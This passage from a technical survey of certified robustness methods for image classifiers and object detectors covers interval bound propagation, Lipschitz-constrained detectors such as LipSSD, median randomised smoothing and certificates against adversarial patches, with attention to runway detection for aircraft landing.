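Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how IBP training affects a network's weights. They started with networks that have only linear layers, where the exact bounds are easy to compute. For two layers W₁ and W₂ and an input radius ε, the outputs vary by |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP calculates |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's bound can be larger because it removes the signs before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms can't cancel.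 For example, suppose the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second layer computes the sum and difference of those. The outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂, which each vary by 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius. Here it is 0.5. With random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. IBP training raises it almost to 1, where IBP is exact, and does so in ReLU networks too. This largely explains the puzzle, since the bound is loose for most networks but training on it produces networks for which it is nearly exact.

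IBP is exact only for a restricted group of networks. Suppose two linear layers together map d inputs to d outputs, and none of the weights is zero. For IBP to be exact, any three signs in a two-by-two block of the combined matrix must determine the fourth. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are then free, or 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100. Such a network cannot compute both the sum and the difference of the same two inputs. This looks like a particular handicap for locating objects, because edges are differences between neighbouring pixels. However, weights of zero relax the condition, and real networks don't have to meet it exactly.

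The experiments showed the same trade-off in ReLU networks. Training without IBP barely raised the tightness of the IBP bounds and gave better ordinary accuracy but less robustness. SABR and similar methods raised tightness more, though not as much as pure IBP, and performed better overall than pure IBP. A network can therefore be robust, and a strong verifier can prove it, even when the IBP bounds are not nearly exact. Making networks wider improved the best certified accuracy, but making them deeper did not, which is discouraging for detectors because their backbones are deep.

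Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for every continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it arbitrarily closely and has IBP bounds arbitrarily close to exact. The theorem doesn't imply that training would find this network or that it would have a practical size. Matthew Mirman and colleagues later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The two results are compatible because in the first the network is chosen to suit the function and the required precision, while in the second the property is chosen after the network is fixed. Mirman's result therefore doesn't rule out certifying a given task with intervals.

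### What the certificates cost in accuracy

The clearest measurements of how much ordinary accuracy certified training gives up come from image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues compared the four methods using the same seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog. Certified training always trades ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and earlier papers usually reported a single point on that trade-off, often tuned by hand. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically over each method's settings, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and kept every setting that no other setting beat on both measures. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the resulting networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

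The table gives one result for each method, in per cent. Where Kaulen and colleagues listed two settings, it shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. A limit of 2/255 means each colour value can change independently by up to two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. "Clean" is the accuracy on unchanged images.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
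| IBP | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 | 60.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |

Good networks with ordinary training exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even when the certificates cover changes of only two brightness steps, the certified networks misclassify about one in five unchanged images, and at eight steps they misclassify almost half. These error rates are too high for use in an aircraft, even with certificates.

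Careful tuning also made recent progress look smaller. In the earlier literature, the best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 57.1% for CROWN-IBP and 64.4% for MTL-IBP, a gap of 7.3 points. After the search, the gap was 3.6 points, and the difference in clean accuracy between the same pairs of networks had shrunk from 11.2 points to 3.5. Much of MTL-IBP's apparent advantage came from poor settings for CROWN-IBP. For example, later work dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary to the verified loss. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved. Plain IBP reached 35.0% in 2021, and the highest published figure for any of the four methods is 35.4%.

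Even these figures are somewhat too high. To stay comparable with earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, a practice they call "clearly problematic". When they repeated the search at 2/255 using separate validation images, every method did worse.

The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, plain IBP achieved 98.5% clean accuracy and 94.0% certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, the strongest setting reached 39.8% clean accuracy and 30.7% certified accuracy against changes of only up to 1/255. Runway detection has one class and standardised markings, so its classification part may be closer to MNIST, but none of these benchmarks tests localisation.

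Certified training also doesn't remove the need for a slow verifier. For one published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51.4% of the images and a complete one certified 63.2%. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of computing to verify the selected MTL-IBP networks for that benchmark. A limit of 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions. Verifying a single image can already take minutes on a detector, so gaining those extra percentage points would take much more computing time there.

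### The effect of the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order in which it processes the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for each network, allowing five minutes per proof. At a pixel change of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points. On a NASA dataset for spotting frost on Mars, certified robustness varied by 5 to 12 points, depending on the size of the perturbation.

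Le and Cao compared these numbers with eleven papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and concluded that such results are probably unconvincing. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nothing in the loss rewarded their networks for robustness, whereas certified training controls the bounds directly. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, and the networks differ in other ways, but most of the extreme variance probably comes from not training for robustness. Some may also come from verification time, because a robust network counts as uncertified if the proof takes more than five minutes.

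For someone who needs only one good network, picking the seed with the best results is legitimate in that each certificate holds however the network was found. But the network may not do as well on new images. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and found that a network's results on the two halves were strongly correlated for the digits but only weakly for the frost images. Chance alone would weaken the frost correlation, because each half has only 50 images and the differences between the frost networks are fairly small. Still, the weak correlation is a reason to choose the network on one set of images and report its certified accuracy on another. The results in the previous section come from one trained network per design, so some of the differences between those detectors could also be due to the seed.

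### The one certified runway detector

In *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, a 2025 image-processing conference paper, Nirala and Sarkar trained a modified YOLOv2 detector to find runways in small LARD crops. They used IBP for both training and certification. They let every pixel change independently within a fixed limit. This is a harder perturbation set than a change in brightness, contrast or blur because it has tens of thousands of free parameters instead of one.

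The certificates come from bound propagation alone, with no branch-and-bound, so checking an image should take little more computation than running the network a few times. This speed is the main advantage of training on IBP bounds, since a network adapted to them doesn't need a slow verifier. However, Brückner and colleagues count the detector among the "toy models" that don't extend to realistic architectures, and they group it with earlier work that doesn't support grids of several sizes, nonlinear box formulas or full anchor structures. A standard YOLOv2 has anchors and an exponential box formula, so their description suggests that the modifications removed much of what makes such a detector hard to certify. The result is best read as showing that a small network can learn to find a runway while training on interval bounds. It doesn't settle whether a full-size detector could do the same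 without losing too much accuracy.

The July 2026 survey of certified detection by Lébé and colleagues lists no later attempt to train a detector on certified bounds. The closest example in common use is the reduced YOLOv2 from the verification competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it was trained on adversarial examples with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Both techniques make the network easier to verify, but neither puts a worst-case bound into the loss. Even adversarial training takes a great deal of computation when extended directly from classifiers to detectors, according to Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) in *Detection as Regression*.

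### What a certified detection loss would contain

A certified classifier needs a lower limit on one kind of quantity, the margin between the right class and each wrong one. A detector has to satisfy several conditions at once. Take an image with one runway and a detector with a single class. Anchor k is the one responsible for the runway, s_j is the score of the box from anchor j, and IoU_j is that box's overlap with the true box. Write low(·) for a proven lower limit over the whole perturbation set, τ for the required score and t for the required IoU. The function h(u) = max(0, −u) is zero when a condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. The conditions that Brückner and colleagues check after training then suggest a loss of this form:

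L_det = h(low(s_k) − τ) + h(low(IoU_k) − t) + Σ h(max{low(s_k − s_j), low(IoU_j) − t}),

where the sum runs over every rival anchor j.

If L_det is zero, the highest-scoring box is acceptable for every image in the set, leaving aside exact ties. If that box comes from anchor k, the first two terms guarantee its score and overlap. If it comes from a rival j, low(s_k − s_j) must be negative, so the last term can be zero only if the rival's box overlaps the runway well enough. In practice, one would weight the terms and combine them with the ordinary detection loss, as Gowal and colleagues did for classifiers.

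The score term is the most similar to classification and should cause the least trouble. Its main risk is saturation, because detectors usually convert a raw score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which is almost flat at both ends. If the proven lower limit of the raw score is −10, the probability and the slope are both about 0.00005, which provides almost no training signal. Applying the condition to the raw score avoids this. With several classes, multiplying separate lower limits for the object and class probabilities gives a lower limit than necessary when the two can't both be low in the same image.

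The IoU term can lose its gradient. If every predicted edge of the 100 by 40 pixel box can be off by r pixels either way, narrowing the limits raises the lowest IoU while r is below 20. Once r reaches 20, the top and bottom edges can meet, so the lowest IoU is 0 and stays there for any larger r. A small change in the weights then doesn't change the term. For a distant runway that is 10 by 7 pixels in the image, this happens at r = 3.5. Limits are widest early in training, so the term would be least useful when the network has most to learn. The exponential in the box formula makes this worse. If the width offset lies between −5 and 5, an anchor 80 pixels wide gives a box between about half a pixel and almost 12,000 pixels wide.

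Increasing ε gradually would help here, as it does for classifiers. Training could also begin by penalising the largest possible distance between each offset and its target, then switch to the IoU once the limits are narrow enough. The offset penalty always has a slope, however wide the limits are. Even after the switch, the lowest IoU comes from a single box in a finite list of candidates, so the gradient reaches only the limits that define that box and jumps when another candidate becomes the worst. Brückner and colleagues also note that IoU has a kink wherever a predicted edge coincides with a true one, which is where training moves the predicted edge. ReLU has a similar kink and networks train well with it, so the flat region is probably the bigger problem.

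For landing, the predicted box should also contain the whole runway, which is much easier to train for than IoU. Containment only requires that the upper bound on the predicted left edge is no further right than the true left edge, and likewise for the other three sides. Each requirement is linear in one edge, so its gradient never vanishes while it is violated.

The rival anchors are likely to be the hardest part. The reduced YOLOv2 has 844 of them for every image, and larger detectors have thousands. Neighbouring anchors' scores depend on nearly the same pixels, so they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose anchor k has a raw score of 0.9 and its neighbour 0.7, and that darkening or brightening the image lowers or raises both by the same amount, up to 0.3. The difference is always 0.2. If IBP bounds each score separately, it can only show that the difference is at least 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4,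 so the loss penalises a failure that can't occur. Certified classifiers reduce this problem by subtracting one class's final-layer weights from another's before computing the bound. The same method works for anchors in the same grid cell, because their scores are computed from the same final-layer inputs. Anchors in different cells share features only in earlier layers, and IBP doesn't carry that dependence through to the final layer.

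The maximum inside the last term creates another difficulty. A rival is harmless if its score is low enough or its box is good enough, and the gradient follows whichever condition is currently closer to being met. Training might therefore spend a long time lowering the score of a neighbouring rival whose box could easily have been corrected. The sum also includes hundreds of rivals, so the detector could reduce it by making all scores nearly constant, which would make it worse at finding the runway. Nobody seems to have measured how serious these effects are.

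The loss would need further terms to handle NMS and images with several objects. NMS decides whether to delete a box by comparing a value with a threshold. This comparison has no useful gradient, so the loss would have to use conditions that make the outcome of NMS certain. To rule out false detections, it is enough to keep the upper limit of the score below τ at every anchor away from the runway. For several objects, the loss could follow Liu and colleagues' argument, which requires every neighbour that could delete a good box to overlap the object well enough itself.

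The perturbation set also has to match the changes that occur in real images. To include brightness changes of up to 0.1, a box that lets every pixel vary independently must have ε = 0.1, which is more than 25/255 and over three times the level at which certified classifiers reach only 35%. Training on such a box would lower accuracy to protect against images that no brightness change produces. IBP can avoid this for brightness by starting from exact intervals for the first layer, because a uniform change b shifts each neuron there by b times the sum of its weights. The weights of the contrast neuron x₁ − x₂ sum to zero, so its interval has zero width.

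Camera movement has no such shortcut, because every pixel then shows a different part of the scene. Ordinary training also falls furthest short on camera movement. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports on a simple classifier that only has to detect whether the runway is visible, trained on LARD without any robustness objective. The verifier certified 16% of the test images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and 1% when it could rotate by one degree.

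## Limiting how far the output can move

Bound propagation has to follow every neuron and start again for each new image. Other methods limit a detector's sensitivity with a rule that holds for every image. One builds the network from layers that can't magnify a change in their input. Another leaves the network as it is, runs it on many noisy copies of the image and uses the median result.

### One constant for the whole network

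A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a change (the ℓ2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Finding the smallest valid L for a deep network is intractable. An upper limit is easy, however, because the constants of successive layers multiply. If layers f₁ and f₂ have constants l₁ and l₂, then

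‖f₂(f₁(x′)) − f₂(f₁(x))‖ ≤ l₂ · ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x)‖ ≤ l₂ · l₁ · ‖x′ − x‖,

and the same step works for any number of layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the most it can lengthen any change. ReLU has a constant of 1.

The two-pixel network from the previous section has a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a margin of b − 2a. Its first layer multiplies the length of every change by √2, and its last layer by at most √(1² + 2²) = √5, so L = √10 ≈ 3.16. At pixel values of 0.6 and 0.4 the margin is 0.6, so the certificate guarantees that no change shorter than 0.6/3.16 ≈ 0.19 can bring it down to zero. In this case the bound is exact, because pixel values of about 0.66 and 0.22 do give a margin of zero. The certificate also covers every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, since these have length at most 0.14. For that set,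 IBP could only guarantee a margin of at least 0.

A classifier usually outputs several scores rather than one margin. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the gap between the top two can shrink by at most √2 · d, which happens when the top score falls by d/√2 and the second rises by the same amount. If the top score leads by m, the label therefore stays the same for any input change shorter than m/(√2 · L). With m = 0.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.42.

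Such a radius is small for a large image, because Euclidean length adds up over all the pixels. Brightening a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by 0.1 moves it a distance of 177. Lipschitz certificates are therefore better suited to faint or very localised changes than to changes in lighting.

### Layers that preserve length

The product of the layers' constants can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value brings the product down to 1. However, the two layers together then shrink every input to a quarter of its size, and over many layers the gradient used for training shrinks toward zero.

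Orthogonal layers avoid both problems, because all their singular values are 1. LipSSD, the detector by Lébé and colleagues, uses them throughout its backbone. A convolution applies the same small kernel all over the image, and written out as one matrix it is far too large to constrain directly. The team instead reshapes the kernel into a small matrix M, scales it, and repeats the update

M ← (3/2)M − (1/2)M Mᵀ M.

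This update pushes every singular value towards 1. A value that starts at 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one update, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. A final correction factor makes the whole convolution 1-Lipschitz. One layer of the original SSD design, a dilated convolution whose kernel skips pixels, needs a different construction.

The network also replaces ReLU, which discards negative values and their gradients, with GroupSort, which keeps all the values and their gradients because it only sorts values within small groups. Most pooling layers take the Euclidean length of each block instead of its maximum. One layer still uses max pooling with overlapping blocks. Each input to that layer feeds up to nine blocks, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is √9 = 3.

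A network that can't magnify anything also can't inflate its scores to reduce the training loss, which makes the scale of the loss important. Lébé and colleagues train the classification part with

(1/τ) · CE(τ · f(x), y),

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and τ is called the temperature. With two classes and a margin of 1, the slope of this loss is 0.27 for τ = 1 but only 0.00005 for τ = 10. At a low τ, training therefore keeps widening margins that are already positive. At a high τ it concentrates on the cases that are still wrong or nearly so, which improves ordinary accuracy and reduces robustness.

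### What LipSSD gains

The table shows mAP@50 on unchanged images and under three attacks. SLipSSD is a variant that multiplies the output of each convolution by a factor based on the layer's size, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant. The attacks could make changes of length up to 3 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and up to 1 on the other two datasets. A change of length 3, spread evenly over one of VOC's 300 by 300 pixel images, alters each colour value by about one and a half brightness steps.

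| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Objects vanish | False objects | Boxes shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 33.2 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 27.5 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 70.4 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
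| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 24.4 | 34.8 | 15.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 20.3 |

The extra robustness barely reduces clean accuracy on runways, but reduces it by 22 points on VOC. Part of the drop on VOC may come from training from scratch, which is necessary because existing pretrained backbones don't satisfy the orthogonality constraint. Training takes about twice as long as for a standard SSD. Afterwards the weights go into ordinary convolutions, so the detector runs as fast as a standard SSD.

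FCOS, an anchor-free detector, benefited even more from the same treatment. On LARD, its score rose from 5.2 to 82.4 under the vanishing attack and from 2.2 to 37.4 under the box-shifting attack, though its clean accuracy fell from 96.5 to 88.8.

The team also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training on VOC and raised the attack budget to 5. Under a mislabelling attack, the combined detector scored 53.7, compared with 38.4 for a standard SSD with the same adversarial training. This was the largest gain on an unseen attack and is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 15 points". Gains on the other three unseen attacks were between 1.6 and 5.2 points, and the combined detector did slightly worse than the standard SSD on the two attacks used in training. The Lipschitz layers therefore seem to help against attacks not used in training.

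### Why LipSSD has no certificate

All these scores come from attacks, and a better attack could lower them. LipSSD's design limits how far its classification scores can move when the image changes, but Lébé and colleagues left the box head unconstrained because it is still unclear how well Lipschitz networks can do regression. Without a Lipschitz constant for the box head, an arbitrarily small change in the image could in principle move a box a long way. On LARD, the box-shifting attack was the most damaging one they tried. The unconstrained box head may be one reason, although with any detector, a small shift in the box around a small runway lowers the IoU sharply.

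NMS, the confidence cut-off and IoU matching all use thresholds, so their results can jump even if the box head is constrained. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the product rule cannot give a bound that covers these steps.

A certificate would therefore have to use the constants up to the raw scores and offsets and then switch to another argument. If the constants limited the change in a width offset of 0.22 to at most 0.05, an 80-pixel anchor would give a box between about 95 and 105 pixels wide. The methods that Brückner and colleagues use for IoU and for rival anchors could then start from such limits. They would need limits on thousands of outputs, but these would require almost no computation. Nobody seems to have built this combination yet.

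For semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) did obtain certificates this way. Each correctly labelled pixel has its own radius, m/(√2 · L). An attacker has to share one budget among all the pixels, and flipping a set of them takes a budget of at least the square root of the sum of their squared radii. If the four least secure pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, flipping the first three takes at least √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71, and flipping all four takes at least 0.93. An attacker with a budget of 0.75 can therefore flip at most three pixels.

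The calculation only requires sorting the radii and adding up their squares. The team certified street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than with randomised smoothing. Like LipSSD, the network needs special training. A limit on the number of wrong pixels doesn't guarantee a good box, because one wrong pixel far from the runway can stretch the box drawn around the runway. However, Santa Cruz and colleagues assume this kind of limit in their pose guarantee.

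Network size is no longer the main obstacle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, these classifiers improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. But the type of layer still matters. Lébé and colleagues ruled out transformer-based detectors because nobody has a satisfactory way to constrain self-attention.

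### The median of many noisy runs

Randomised smoothing can certify a detector's final output, including the effect of NMS, because it treats the entire detector as a black box. Chiang and colleagues introduced a version for detectors in 2020. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and reports the median of each box coordinate.

To see why the median is stable, pick any position y and let P be the share of noisy copies of the image for which the box's left edge is at or to the left of y. An attacker changes the image by a distance of at most ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The two clouds of noisy images overlap heavily, so P can't change much. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the new share is at least

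Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − ε/σ).

In the worst case, the detector outputs "left of y" for all images on one side of a plane and "right of y" for all the others, and the attacker pushes the image straight across that plane. σ · Φ⁻¹(P) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the image, however erratically the detector behaves.

Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ = 1.44. Let y be the 92.5th percentile of the left edges for the original image. Since Φ⁻¹(0.925) is also 1.44, at least Φ(0) = 50% of the left edges for the attacked image are at or to the left of y, so their median can't lie to the right of y. By the same argument, it can't lie to the left of the original image's 7.5th percentile. Both limits are computed from the original image alone and hold for every attacked version of it.

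The exact percentiles are unknown, but sorted samples can bound them. With 2,000 runs, the number of left edges below the true 92.5th percentile follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,850 and standard deviation 12. Roughly the 1,900th value in the sorted list is therefore an upper limit with 99.999% confidence, and roughly the 100th value is the lower limit. The other three edges are bounded the same way. As in VerifIoU, checking 16 boxes then gives the worst IoU. The class label is treated as a fifth coordinate and is certified only if its two limits agree.

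Averaging the runs would give much weaker limits than taking their median. If the left edge can lie between 0 and 640 pixels and its mean is 320, the bound guarantees only that the mean stays between 48 and 592, even if all the runs agree closely. The bound for the median depends on how much the runs differ.

The number of boxes can also vary from run to run. If the detector misses the first of three cars in one run, the second car moves up to first place in the list, and its coordinates are mixed with those of the first. Chiang and colleagues reduce such mix-ups by sorting boxes by location and by keeping separate lists for each class and each cell of a 3 by 3 grid over the image. They fill empty places with infinity, so if a car is alone in its list and the detector misses it in more than about 100 of the 2,000 runs, its upper limit is infinite and it gets no certificate.

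### What smoothing certifies, and its cost

The method needs no retraining, but detectors perform poorly on very noisy images, so the team put a ready-made denoising network in front of the detector. They tested a YOLOv3 detector on 5,000 images from COCO, a set of photographs with 80 object classes. With the denoiser, smoothing lowered average precision from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified average precision was 4.2%. Without the denoiser, average precision after smoothing was 9.5% and certified average precision was 0.4%.

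These certificates cover only very faint changes. In a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, a change of length 0.36 spread evenly alters each value by about a tenth of a brightness step. The bound is probably loose, since an attack within the same radius lowered recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1%. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from 5 noise samples, so it may have been too weak to find the worst case.

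Median smoothing's certificates rely on sampling, like those of Liu and colleagues, but they cover every perturbation within the radius, including the one an attacker would compute. Their small error probability is the chance that the sampled limits are invalid.

The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, not the original one, so the vehicle has to run the smoothed detector in operation. At 30 frames per second and 2,000 runs per frame, this takes 60,000 runs a second. The vehicle can use fewer runs per frame, but that makes the estimated median less precise.

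Recent work has reduced this computation for classifiers. According to *RRISE* (2026), standard smoothing can use 100,000 samples per image, and certifying 50,000 ImageNet images took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes each. RRISE trains a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling, then calibrates its predictions so that the certified radii are valid with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is almost ten times faster than standard smoothing because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Neither method handles boxes, and even with a tenfold reduction, a detector would still need 200 runs per frame.

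### Cameras and lidar together

When the car ahead rotates by a few degrees, many camera pixels change completely, and so do the points that a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) records. Small pixel changes therefore describe a turning or braking car poorly. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends median smoothing to such movements for detectors that combine camera and lidar data.

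Their method divides the range of movement into small steps, for instance 600 steps of 0.1 degrees between −30 and 30 degrees. It smooths the detector at each step and uses the percentile argument to cover the angles in between. Camera and lidar can have different noise levels, σ_c and σ_l. If M_c and M_l are the largest distances from any camera image or lidar scan in the range to its nearest neighbour on the grid, then

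√(M_c²/σ_c² + M_l²/σ_l²)

takes the place of ε/σ. For example, with both noise levels at 0.25, M_c = 0.20 and M_l = 0.15, the result is 1, and the relevant percentiles are the 16th and the 84th.

To compute the distances, Huang and colleagues assume that within a small enough step, the sensor data changes most at its end points. They checked this by experiment but did not prove it, so the certificate depends on this assumption. They also need the sensor data at every grid point, which they took from the driving simulator CARLA.

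The table shows what percentage of 62 simulated scenes have a certificate, at 95% confidence. "Found" means the detector always reports the car ahead with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Placed" means the detector's three-dimensional box always has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. In the last two columns, the car's distance varies between 10 and 15 metres.

| Detector | Sensors | Found, ±10° | Placed, ±10° | Found, ±30° | Placed, ±30° | Found, 10–15 m | Placed, 10–15 m |
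|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 | 100 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline result for rotation is 100% certified detection and 53.2% certified IoU, but these figures come from different detectors. Only CLOCs has both kinds of certificate at ±30 degrees, and its two percentages don't show how many scenes have both. The claim that combining sensors improves robustness is only partly right, because the camera-only detector keeps more detection certificates than CLOCs at ±30 degrees.

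Some of the zeros come from loose bounds. At ±10 degrees, the smoothed FocalsConv still produced an acceptable box in every scene at the worst angle the team could find, but no scene got a certificate. The IoU bound divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union. The interval calculation that failed for two-dimensional boxes did much the same, so this bound may also lose a lot of precision.

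Huang and colleagues trained all four detectors on data with added noise. The camera images measured only 64 by 87 pixels, and one rotation certificate took 600,000 noisy samples. The certificates can be computed before deployment, but each covers a single simulated scene with one car moving in one prescribed way. Still, a certificate that covers physical movement is much closer to what a driver would care about than one that covers pixel noise.

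### Patches that hide objects

An attacker who can't touch the camera can still put a printed sticker in the scene. The pixels in that patch can take any value, which allows a huge change by the measures used so far. Turning a colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels from black to white is a change of length 55, compared with the 0.36 in Chiang and colleagues' certificates. A patch can even hide an object that it doesn't touch. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that attacks designed with knowledge of an existing defence can substantially bypass it, so a proof would be especially valuable.

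*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) provided the first certificate. It pairs an ordinary detector with a second network that only judges where objects are present. The second network is a BagNet, fine-tuned on the detection data, in which each feature depends on just 33 by 33 pixels of the image. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most 8 of the 48 columns and 8 of the 48 rows in the grid of features. For the proof, Xiang and Mittal set all the affected scores to zero, their lowest possible value, and check whether enough evidence for the object remains. If it does and the ordinary detector reports no box there, the system raises an alert.

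The certificate therefore guarantees that the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alert, which doesn't include a location. With a YOLOv4 detector on VOC, the certificate covered 24.6% of objects when the patch was far from the object and 7.5% when it was on the object. The system also raised false alerts on 4% of clean images.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed both the alerts and the special training. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 masked images. It then runs an unmodified detector on each one. If a line separates the patch from enough of the object, one of these images shows that part of the object without the patch, so the attacker cannot influence the detector's output on that image.

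The object then appears in many masked images, so the method has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit this step. It deletes a masked box only if more than a share τ of its area, 60% by default, lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap. Let B be the masked box and T the true box. If the method deletes B, the box that replaces it covers more than

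(τ · area of B − area of B outside T) / area of T

of the object. Suppose the detector sees only the left 60 pixels of a runway 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and draws an exact box around them. The final output is then certain to cover more than 0.6 × 2,400/4,000 = 36% of the runway.

With a single patch covering 1% of the image, the best version certified 68.0% of VOC objects when the patch was far from the object, 55.2% when it was close and 22.5% when it was on the object. Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point. Xiang and colleagues needed eight graphics processors and further optimisation to reach 25 frames per second.

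Those percentages count an object as certified if the output box overlaps it at all. The formula can't guarantee more than a share τ of the object, so at the default setting it never certifies that a box contains the whole runway. The certificate also doesn't limit the size of the box. If the attacker makes the detector report a "runway" that fills the image, the method deletes the correct masked boxes as duplicates, and the certificate still holds. ObjectSeeker proves that an object can't go completely unnoticed, but it guarantees very little about where the object is and doesn't rule out false objects.

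Distant runways are a problem for any patch certificate. A patch covering 1% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image is 102 pixels wide and can hide a distant runway completely. Several patches at once are also difficult, because the method must then try combinations of masks, and 120 masks form more than 7,000 pairs. *DisPatch* (2025) tested ObjectSeeker on images that mostly contained several patches and found that its performance dropped significantly. DisPatch's own defence, which uses an image-generating diffusion model, did better in those tests but has no certificate.

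Later work on certificates has mostly returned to classifiers. One exception is *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025), which reports provable accuracy for an adversarially trained detector, Ad_YOLO+, against square patches anywhere in the image. However, it measures top-1 accuracy, which scores the class and not the position of the box. *CertMask* (2025) proves that a chosen set of masks will cover a patch and needs less computation than earlier methods, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify that a system will detect harmful patches, and extend this to images that the classifier already gets wrong.

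*MRCert* (2026) may be the most relevant of these newer methods for use in a vehicle. ObjectSeeker computes its certificates in advance, from clean images with known true boxes, whereas a vehicle on the road has only the current camera image, which may already contain a patch. MRCert can certify images in both situations, but it still protects only a classifier's label.

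## Describing what the camera can see

Most of the certificates so far cover limited changes to the pixels of one recorded image. An aircraft's movement changes its camera images differently. With the camera from the LARD 2.0 scenario, a turn of one degree shifts the whole scene by about 15 pixels, so white markings appear where there was dark asphalt, and asphalt where there was grass. Flying from 1,000 to 900 metres away widens the runway in the image from 40 to 44 pixels, which has a similar effect along its edges.

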